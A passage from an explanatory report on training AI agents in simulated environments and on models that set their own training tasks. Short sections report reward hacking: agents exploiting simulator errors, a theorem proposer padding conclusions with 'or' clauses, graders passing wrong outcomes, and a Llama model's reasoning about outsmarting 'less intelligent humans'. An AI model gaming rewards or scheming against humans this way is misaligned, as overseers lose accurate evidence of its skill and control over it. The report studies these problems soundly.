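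Other generators start from more realistic material. In *Agent-World* (2026), a research agent collects data from the web to fill the databases, and a coding agent then writes and tests the tools.

### Language models that play the environment

Developers who write an application in advance have to decide what it can do, but a world model can respond to any action, including ones its developers never considered. DreamGym, a system from Meta and several universities, trains agents with a world model.

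In *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the world model is an 8-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on recorded interactions with the original environment. Its input is the agent's action, the task, the history so far, and a few similar interactions from a store of past experience. It generates reasoning about the action's consequences, then outputs the next observation and whether the agent has succeeded. For a web page, the observation is a short list of the visible elements instead of full HTML.

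DreamGym also creates new tasks by varying existing ones. It prioritizes tasks on which the agent's rewards vary most. With rewards of 1 and 0 and a success rate of p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. GRPO also works best at that success rate.

The researchers compared practice in DreamGym with practice in the original environments. The table gives the success rates of an 8-billion-parameter agent trained with GRPO. WebShop imitates a shopping site, ALFWorld is a text game about household chores, and WebArena-Lite contains tasks on several imitation websites.

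| Where the agent practised | Steps in the original environment | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original environment | 80,000 | 65.0% | 70.9% | 6.1% |
| DreamGym | 0 | 63.9% | 66.3% | 9.1% |
| DreamGym, then the original | 5,000 | 75.0% | 75.9% | 9.7% |

On WebShop and ALFWorld, agents trained only in DreamGym did nearly as well as agents trained only in the original environments. Agents that trained in DreamGym and then briefly in the original environments did best, and they used a sixteenth as many real steps as training only there. The zero in the second row doesn't count the recorded steps used to train the world model, but the method didn't need many. With 10,000 recorded steps, the agent still succeeded at more than half of the WebShop tasks.

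The WebArena results are weaker than they look. Chen and colleagues describe success rates above 30%, but their results table lists 9 to 15% for agents that practised in DreamGym. WebArena-Lite has 165 tasks, so the difference between 6.1% and 9.1% is five tasks. The savings were clearer. Training in DreamGym took between a fifth and a third of the time and computing needed to train on the original websites.

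Without reasoning, success on WebShop fell from 63.9% to 55.8%, and the simulated pages contained more false information. Without the store of past experience, success fell to 59.2%.

### Training the simulator at scale

DreamGym needs a separate world model for each environment. Alibaba's Qwen team trained a single world model on more than 10 million recorded interactions from seven kinds of environment, including terminals, websites and phones. On the team's own benchmark (*Qwen-AgentWorld*, 2026), the largest version scored 58.7 out of 100 for prediction quality, slightly ahead of GPT-5.4. It scored only 37.8 at imitating a search engine, because a model can't predict the contents of web pages it hasn't seen.

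Specialised training made the simulator more useful. The team generated 4,000 simulated environments for OpenClaw, a general-purpose assistant that handles email, files and scheduling. An agent improved from 47.9 to 55.0 on one benchmark after practising with the specialised simulator, but scored 47.8 after practising with a general-purpose Qwen model instead. The Agent World Model experiment, in which generated programs beat GPT-5 as a simulator, doesn't settle which approach is better, because GPT-5 had no such specialised training.

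Plain simulation sometimes failed even with the specialised model. On Tool Decathlon, a benchmark covering 32 software applications, the agent's score fell from 32.4 to 31.5. The team then described the application's hidden state to the simulator and told it to return occasional errors, split long results across several pages, or leave out part of an answer. With these more detailed instructions, the agent's score rose to 36.1. On MCPMark, another benchmark with automatically checked tasks, the score was 21.5 before training, 24.6 after plain simulation and 33.8 after simulation with the detailed instructions.

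For web search, the team avoided having to predict real pages by inventing fictional worlds. One was set in 2029 and had its own smartphone market. A database of a few hundred made-up facts kept each world consistent, and the agent couldn't answer from memory because the facts existed nowhere else. After 60 training steps in these worlds, an agent scored 50.3 on WideSearch, which requires collecting real information from the web. An agent trained for the same number of steps with a live search engine scored 45.6.

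The simulation had an advantage because it was less realistic. Its search results were designed to leave out the full answer, so the agent learned to open pages, and the number it opened per attempt rose from 2.5 to 4. With the live search engine, the number fell to 1.5 because the short summaries in real search results were often good enough.

World models can also generate images. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, turns a written description into a three-dimensional world that a user can move through in real time. At launch, its worlds stayed consistent for a few minutes. Later that year, the company reported that SIMA 2, an agent built on its Gemini model to play 3D games, could follow instructions in Genie 3's worlds and improve by practising in them. These worlds suit navigation better than office work, because tasks such as editing a spreadsheet require readable text,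 and Genie 3 usually produced legible text only if the description included it.

### Success that exists only in the simulation

A simulated application can look convincing and still be wrong. In *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an agent play ALFWorld while a language model predicted the game's responses. They then replayed the same actions in the real game.

| World model | Success in the real game | Success in the simulation | Success when replayed in the real game |
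|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted language model | 93% | 97% | 3% |
| Model with recorded rules and a separate state | 93% | 88% | 85% |

In one attempt, the agent used "put", which the game doesn't support, instead of "move". The command did nothing in the real game, but the prompted model replied that the object was now in place, and its later replies were consistent with that mistake.

The second system first extracts rules and examples from 40 recorded games. During play, it keeps a separate record of what is currently true, and a program checks each proposed change before adding it. The system reported that the agent's "put" command had failed, and the agent then found the right one. Long and colleagues did not train agents in either simulation, so the experiment measures faithfulness, not how much an agent would learn.

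Training a world model on the environment also helps. *From Word to World* (2025) reports that when an agent chose its actions in a fine-tuned world model and those actions were replayed in the real ALFWorld, it succeeded 96% as often as when it played there directly. The figure was 56% in a more open-ended environment that involved searching, but it rose to nearly 100% when the simulation started from real search results.

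Long tasks give errors more time to build up. If a world model makes mistakes independently on 1% of steps, it has about a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of completing 50 steps without a mistake. Accuracy can also fall as an attempt goes on. In *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026), one type of world model passed 96.8% of checks on its state in the first five steps and 91.7% after step 25. The other type fell from 96.1% to 89.4%. *World Models* (2026) describes one remedy from older research, which is to start from a recorded real state and simulate only a few steps before returning to real data.

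An agent runs into these errors by accident, but reinforcement learning also reinforces whatever the simulator rewards. An agent that succeeds by using an impossible command will use it more often, much as simulated robots learned to take shortcuts through spaces they could not have crossed. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a world model as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the order is reversed in the real environment. The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large, as it is for a language model. It also derives a "safe horizon", a length of simulation within which a weaker form of the problem can be avoided.

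Training in simulation can still work despite the theorem. The masked-diffusion study found that practice in its simulations raised agents' scores by up to 47 points in environments for which the world model had not been fine-tuned. But a high score inside a simulation is poor evidence of skill, so developers need to test the agent in the real application.

### Random variation for office software

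Randomly varying the simulated physics helped OpenAI's robot hand cope with the simulator's errors. The same approach for a simulated order system would vary the layout, button labels, response times and how often requests fail. It could also vary the company's rules, such as the largest refund an employee can give without a manager's approval.

This would work well for some errors. If refund limits in training range from $50 to $5,000, the real limit probably falls within that range. The agent would also have a reason to look up the limit each time, just as the robot hand's policy learned to estimate the size of its block from how the block moved.

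But variation can't supply a rule that the designers left out. Suppose the real system locks an order once the warehouse has packed it, and the imitation has no warehouse. The agent won't learn to check whether an order has been packed, however widely the refund limits vary. Similarly, a robot won't learn to handle towels in a simulator without soft objects. Omissions may be more common in imitations of business software, which can have thousands of rules, many specific to one company.

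The Qwen team's directed simulations come closest to testing whether random variation in the training environment helps agents. The simulated errors and incomplete results resemble such variation, and the agents did better in real applications after training. However, the team chose the difficulties to target the agents' weaknesses and also gave the simulator more information, so the experiment doesn't show how much the variation itself contributed.

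A copy of an application can be exact, unlike a simulation of physics. A developer who has the application's code can run it. Without the code, a developer can send the same requests to the original and the copy, compare the responses, and correct the differences. This takes work and access to the original, which helps explain why a detailed imitation of Slack costs so much more than a generated application. Agent World Model and AutoWebWorld avoid this work by imitating a type of application and relying on the agent to adapt to the real one.

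### Simulated people

Many office tasks also involve other people, who can't be reproduced by copying code. Benchmarks such as τ-bench, an earlier version of τ²-bench, use a language model to play the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues replaced that model with 451 people, who played customers in the same 165 tasks with the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

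Most of the general-purpose models were easier to deal with than people. They tended to give all the relevant details at once, stay polite and go along with the agent's mistakes. Only 1% of the messages from GPT-4o, one of the 31 models tested, were short, compared with 29% of those from people. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. When the researchers instructed one model to behave more like the people in the study, some habits improved, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale.

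Simulated customers aren't always easier, though. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared them with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulations overstated the agent's success on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones. They were least accurate as stand-ins for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. Changing the model that played the customer could move the agent's success rate by 9 points.

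τ-bench's grader, which checks whether the database ends in the expected state, had problems too. Zhou and colleagues found that people considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations the grader marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it marked as successes. These people were playing a role with no real money at stake, so their judgement is imperfect too. Still, an agent trained on this reward could learn to produce the right database entry without satisfying the customer.

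Both studies measured how simulated customers affect test results, but not what agents learn from them. An agent trained only with cooperative customers would get little practice at asking for missing information or handling a complaint. Developers could randomly make some customers terse or angry, but they would need records of real conversations to know which behaviours to include and how often.

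A whole organisation is even harder to imitate. In Halluminate's contract task, the agent has to use emails and meeting notes to work out which terms are current. A simulation that let the agent question the people involved would also have to model what each of them knows, what they have forgotten and whose approval matters, none of which an exact copy of the company's email program would provide.

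## Language-model agents: tasks the models set themselves

A simulator gives an agent somewhere to practise, but somebody still has to choose suitable tasks and make them harder as the agent improves. In Go, self-play did this automatically because the opponent improved along with the program. Fixing a bug or booking a flight involves no opponent, so several groups have had language models set tasks as well as solve them. Researchers usually call the model that sets the tasks the proposer and the model that solves them the solver. These can be two models, or one model with two sets of instructions. If the proposer is rewarded most for tasks that the solver sometimes fails, the tasks should get harder as the solver improves.

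### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a model on programming tasks that it wrote itself. Each task uses a short Python program, an input, and the output the program returns. Suppose the program adds up the numbers in a list that are greater than 3. For the input [2, 5, 4], it returns 9. There are three kinds of task:

- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input and predicts the output.
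- In abduction, it sees the program and the output and looks for an input that fits. The list [9] is as good an answer as [2, 5, 4].
- In induction, it sees some inputs and outputs with a short description, and writes the program. Python tests its answer on further examples.

Training starts from a single program that returns its input unchanged. For deduction and abduction, the proposer sees a few of its earlier tasks and has to write a different one. Python runs the new program twice and rejects it if it crashes, uses packages that could do damage, or gives two different outputs. Otherwise, the output becomes the answer key, so the proposer doesn't need to solve its own task.

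The solver then makes several attempts. If its success rate is s, the proposer's basic reward is

0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and 1 − s otherwise.

The formula gives the highest reward for the hardest tasks that the solver can still manage, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. The proposer receives 0.875 if the solver succeeds in one of eight attempts and 0.5 if it succeeds in four. The exact target success rate may not matter much. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) changed the formula to give the highest reward at a 50% success rate, and final accuracy fell by 2%.

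The table gives average scores on three programming and six mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | Code before | Code after | Maths before | Maths after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 | 55.2 | 27.5 | 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B Coder | 51.2 | 54.9 | 18.8 | 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Coder | 56.6 | 61.6 | 23.9 | 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B Coder | 60.0 | 63.6 | 20.2 | 43.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.5 | 31.6 | 3.4 | 6.8 |

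The model improved more at mathematics than at programming, although it practised only on programs. The 7B Coder version of Absolute Zero averaged 50.4 overall, compared with 48.6 for the best earlier model of its size, which had trained on 57,000 problems collected by people. But that earlier model started from the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B, and Absolute Zero reached only 46.8 from the same start. Among models that started from the Coder model, Absolute Zero beat the best earlier result by about six points. Tasks the model set itself were therefore competitive with collected ones, and which did better depended on the starting model.

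Training the proposer contributed little. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, the overall score fell from 46.8 to 45.4. It fell further, to 43.8, when the proposer had no access to its earlier tasks, which suggests that variety in the tasks mattered more than training the proposer to set them at the right difficulty.

The Llama version sometimes produced disturbing reasoning, including an aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues concluded that tasks the models set themselves still require human oversight.

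### What the starting model already knew

A model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. If training raises the rate to 40%, the model becomes much more useful, but its chance of solving the problem at least once in 100 attempts hardly changes. Comparing whether models succeed at least once in many attempts therefore helps distinguish new abilities from more reliable use of old ones.

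Chae and colleagues made this comparison for the 3B and 7B Coder models. The versions trained by Absolute Zero did better with few attempts, while the starting models did slightly better with many, though the latter difference was not statistically significant. Most of the improvement therefore looks like greater reliability.

Chae and colleagues also argue that this kind of training can't produce a solution that the starting model gives zero probability. This limit rules out little, because a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability. The practical difficulty is the familiar problem of sparse rewards.

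### Self-play in text games

In some games, a language model can train by ordinary self-play, without a proposer. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had one model play both sides of tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game, and Kuhn poker (a simplified poker with a three-card deck). The winner received a reward of 1 and the loser −1.

One side in a game often has an advantage, such as moving first in tic-tac-toe. The researchers therefore kept a running average of the results for each side of each game and subtracted that average from the reward. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its performance on reasoning tests fell.

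Qwen3-4B's average score on eight mathematics, science and general-knowledge benchmarks rose from 34.0 to 44.5 after the model trained on all three games. A version trained to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model averaged 39.7. Training against a fixed opponent helped at first, but the gains levelled off once the model found strategies that beat that opponent.

Kuhn poker alone raised the average to 43.4. A three-card game contains little mathematics to learn, so training on it probably strengthened ways of reasoning that the model already had. Liu and colleagues used another model to label such patterns in games and mathematics solutions from late in training. Case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions, while expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of the games and 28% of the solutions. These figures show that both patterns occurred in both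 settings, but not that the games caused the improvement in mathematics.

Models with more prior training gained less. The average rose by 2.0 points for a Llama model trained to follow instructions and by 1.4 for a model already trained on reasoning. This also suggests that the games mainly brought out existing abilities.

### Models that write whole environments

Self-play makes the opponent stronger, but Kuhn poker remains Kuhn poker. Several of the same researchers, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, trained a model to design new environments as well. The designer writes a Python program with Gym's `reset` and `step` functions, including the rules and the reward, and adds a hint. The same model then attempts the environment with and without the hint. The designer's regret is

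average reward with the hint − average reward without it.

In one task about audio settings, the averages were 0.65 and 0.30, so the regret was 0.35. As in PAIRED, the earlier maze-designing method, environments that are impossible or already mastered score zero. The hint replaces PAIRED's second agent.

A hint that gives away the solution also produces high regret. The designer's instructions forbid stating the exact answer, but in one published example the hint came close to doing so, and the average reward rose from 0 to 1. Regret makes up only 40% of the designer's final reward. The other 60% favours environments that the model solves 40 to 60% of the time.

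The designer also receives passages from a collection of 15,000 mathematics and science documents, and it can vary high-regret environments from earlier rounds. The table compares versions of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on eight benchmarks.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 50.2 |
| Fixed environments written in advance by the same model | 51.4 |
| RLVE's hand-built environments with adjustable difficulty | 53.0 |
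| Fixed environments written in advance by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |
| SPADE without the documents | 53.5 |
| SPADE without the memory of earlier environments | 53.2 |
| SPADE without the memory or any training of the designer | 40.5 |
| Full SPADE | 58.3 |

Training on environments that changed with the learner worked better than training on a fixed set written by a stronger model. This is some of the best evidence for self-set tasks, but the average gain makes the method look better than it is, because four of the eight benchmarks are generated puzzles. Scores on those puzzles rose by 6 to 18 points, while scores on competition mathematics rose by only about 1. In the comparisons of SPADE's parts, the researchers also used test scores to pick each version's best checkpoint.

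When the designer wrote imitation software tools instead of games, the model's score rose from 62.0 to 75.9 on ACEBench-Agent, which tests tool use over several steps, and from 49.0 to 52.6 on τ²-bench. Liu and colleagues report that the gains were larger on benchmarks structured more like the generated environments.

### Moving an existing task towards the limit

Adjusting an existing task can be easier than inventing one. In *Envs-FORGE*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) started with 100 command-line tasks and measured how often the agent solved each. A program then chose among six kinds of rewrite. Each kind made the task harder, easier or merely different, and either stayed close to the original skills or moved to neighbouring ones.

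The program assumes that a harder rewrite lowers the success rate by 25 percentage points if it uses the same skills, and by about 16 if it moves to others. Easier rewrites raise it by the same amounts. If the predicted success rate is q, the rewrite scores

exp(−(q − 0.5)² / 0.08),

which is highest at 50%. For a task that the agent solves 80% of the time, a harder version with the same skills has a predicted rate of 55% and a score of 0.97. A different task of equal difficulty scores 0.32. A language model then rewrites the instructions, data, tests, container and reference solution together. The task enters training only if the reference solution passes the tests.

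With 100 such environments, a 35-billion-parameter model improved from 40.0% to 49.2% on a benchmark of command-line tasks. The best method that treated every task alike reached 46.8%. On SWE-bench Verified, the model started at 73.4% and reached 77.1% with the first method and 75.8% with the second. The 25-point shift is an assumption. The experiment compared complete methods, so it doesn't show how much the choice of rewrite contributed.

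### Formal mathematics

For language models, formal mathematics is the nearest equivalent of Go. In a language such as Lean, a theorem and its proof are written as code, and a free program checks every step.

Google DeepMind based its system AlphaProof on AlphaZero. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* reports that AlphaProof trained on millions of problems that software had translated into Lean, and Nature Asia (2025) puts the number at 80 million. A bad translation can still be useful for practice because Lean can check a proof of the translated theorem, even if the author meant a different one.

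For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated millions of variants of each problem and learned from them before solving the original. AlphaProof and a separate geometry system together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a result Google DeepMind (2024) described as silver-medal standard. AlphaProof used both translated problems and ones it generated, whereas AlphaGo Zero needed only the rules of Go.

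*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that AlphaProof's variants came from a fixed language model, and tests whether it works better to train the proposer, the model that writes new theorems. The researchers gave a 7-billion-parameter model 3,323 theorems to prove. For each unsolved theorem, the proposer wrote an easier related one. The proposer's reward combined a score for the new theorem's difficulty with a score for its relevance and clarity, which came from a third copy of the model, called the guide.

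After 6.3 million proof attempts, the small model had solved more of the theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model did with four attempts at each. The new method solved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved. When the proposer was fixed, the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem the proposer produced and had less useful practice.

Without the guide, the proposer learned to exploit its reward. Lean checked every proof correctly, but it doesn't check whether a theorem is worth proving. More than 80% of the proposer's theorems ended in a string of alternatives joined by "or", compared with under 10% of the original theorems, and the conclusions of the proposer's theorems grew to nearly ten times the normal length. The solver had more provable theorems to train on but solved fewer of the original ones. Its estimated long-run solve rate was 65.5%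 without the guide and 67.1% with it, a modest difference given the uncertainty of the estimates.

In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) show mathematically that a proposer moving at random between related theorems can make the number of proved theorems grow exponentially. Their result assumes that the theorems are well connected, so that proving one makes others reachable.

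The computer-checked results of 2026 show what AI can do in a field with an exact checker. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. A checker makes work on that scale easier to trust because it can reject any proof with a gap. These results don't show that self-set tasks produced the models' abilities, since a checker is just as useful to a model trained on problems from people. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) reports that the company's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, about how sharply waves can focus, that month and that a Lean version followed a day later. Lean probably confirmed a finished proof and played little part in the search for it.

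### Repetition and collapse

Bailey and colleagues found that existing self-play methods for language models tend to stop improving during long runs, partly because the proposed tasks get worse. Without the documents, SPADE's designer produced the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row. By one measure, 100 of its environments contained only about 4 distinct ones, compared with 68 when it had the documents.

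When a model proposes its own training tasks, repetition can be hard to spot. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes tasks that look different but require the same reasoning, and proposers that return to old kinds of task in later rounds. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) reports that the variety of tasks stagnated early in training and that standard measures of diversity did not detect this. Limiting the vocabulary available to the proposer helped keep its tasks varied.

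Training can also fail when nothing outside the model checks its answers. Some methods reward a solver for giving the same answer over several attempts, even if that answer is wrong. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) compared rewards generated by the model with rewards from running the code. Training collapsed when the solver's reward came from the model, even in a tiny artificial language with no ambiguous outputs. Giving the proposer access to the true answers made it collapse faster.

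Most office work has no equivalent of Python or Lean to check it. Bailey and colleagues point out that their proposer only had to write a theorem, because Lean supplied the reward. In other fields, the proposer may have to write the grader too. SPADE's designer does this for imitation tools, and automatic checks confirm that its tasks can run and that some tool can meet each goal, but not that the goal represents good work. A designer could invent a refund policy that no sensible company would adopt, write a grader to match, and train the solver to follow it perfectly.

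### Learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton argue that human data is approaching its limits as a source of progress. High-quality text is finite, and a system can't discover what people don't know by imitating them. They expect future agents to learn mostly from the consequences of their own actions, over long periods, with rewards from the world instead of from a person's opinion of each action. Such a system would produce new data as it improved. Zhao and colleagues present Absolute Zero as a step in this direction.

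The counterargument is that today's systems mostly refine what models learned in pretraining. Absolute Zero's advantage disappeared when models were allowed many attempts, and training on three-card poker alone improved mathematics scores almost as much as training on three games together. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that SPADE's designer can't write an environment more complex than its underlying model can express. They also had to supply human-written documents to keep its tasks varied.

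The theorem-proving experiment is the best evidence here for Silver and Sutton's view, because practice on self-set problems led to proofs that ordinary reinforcement learning never found. But the solver already had extensive training in Lean, and people supplied the target theorems. Current evidence suggests that self-set practice mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, and can extend them when there is an exact checker and worthwhile goals. The models in these experiments had at most 35 billion parameters, so larger ones might behave differently.

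### Go's conditions in coding, mathematics and office work

AlphaGo Zero had exact rules, a definite result for every game, an opponent of equal strength, and practice games identical to real ones. The domains in which language-model agents now train meet these conditions to different degrees.

| Condition | Coding | Formal mathematics | Office work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rules | Yes, when the real software runs in the environment | Yes | Sometimes for the software, but not for people |
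| Certain result | Partly, because tests can accept wrong code | Yes, for a stated theorem | Rarely |
| Equal opponent | No | No | No |
| Practice matches real use | Often closely | Yes, for proving stated theorems | Usually only roughly |

A proposer can partly replace the missing opponent, but it is under weaker pressure because it can earn full reward for a pointless task, while a Go program that plays pointless moves loses. Someone still has to decide which theorems matter and what a program should do, and those decisions come before the work that Lean or Python can check.

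Judgement calls are often much of the job in office work. An agent that decides whether an unhappy customer deserves an exception needs a grader that reflects the company's judgement, and a model can't produce such a grader by practising against itself.
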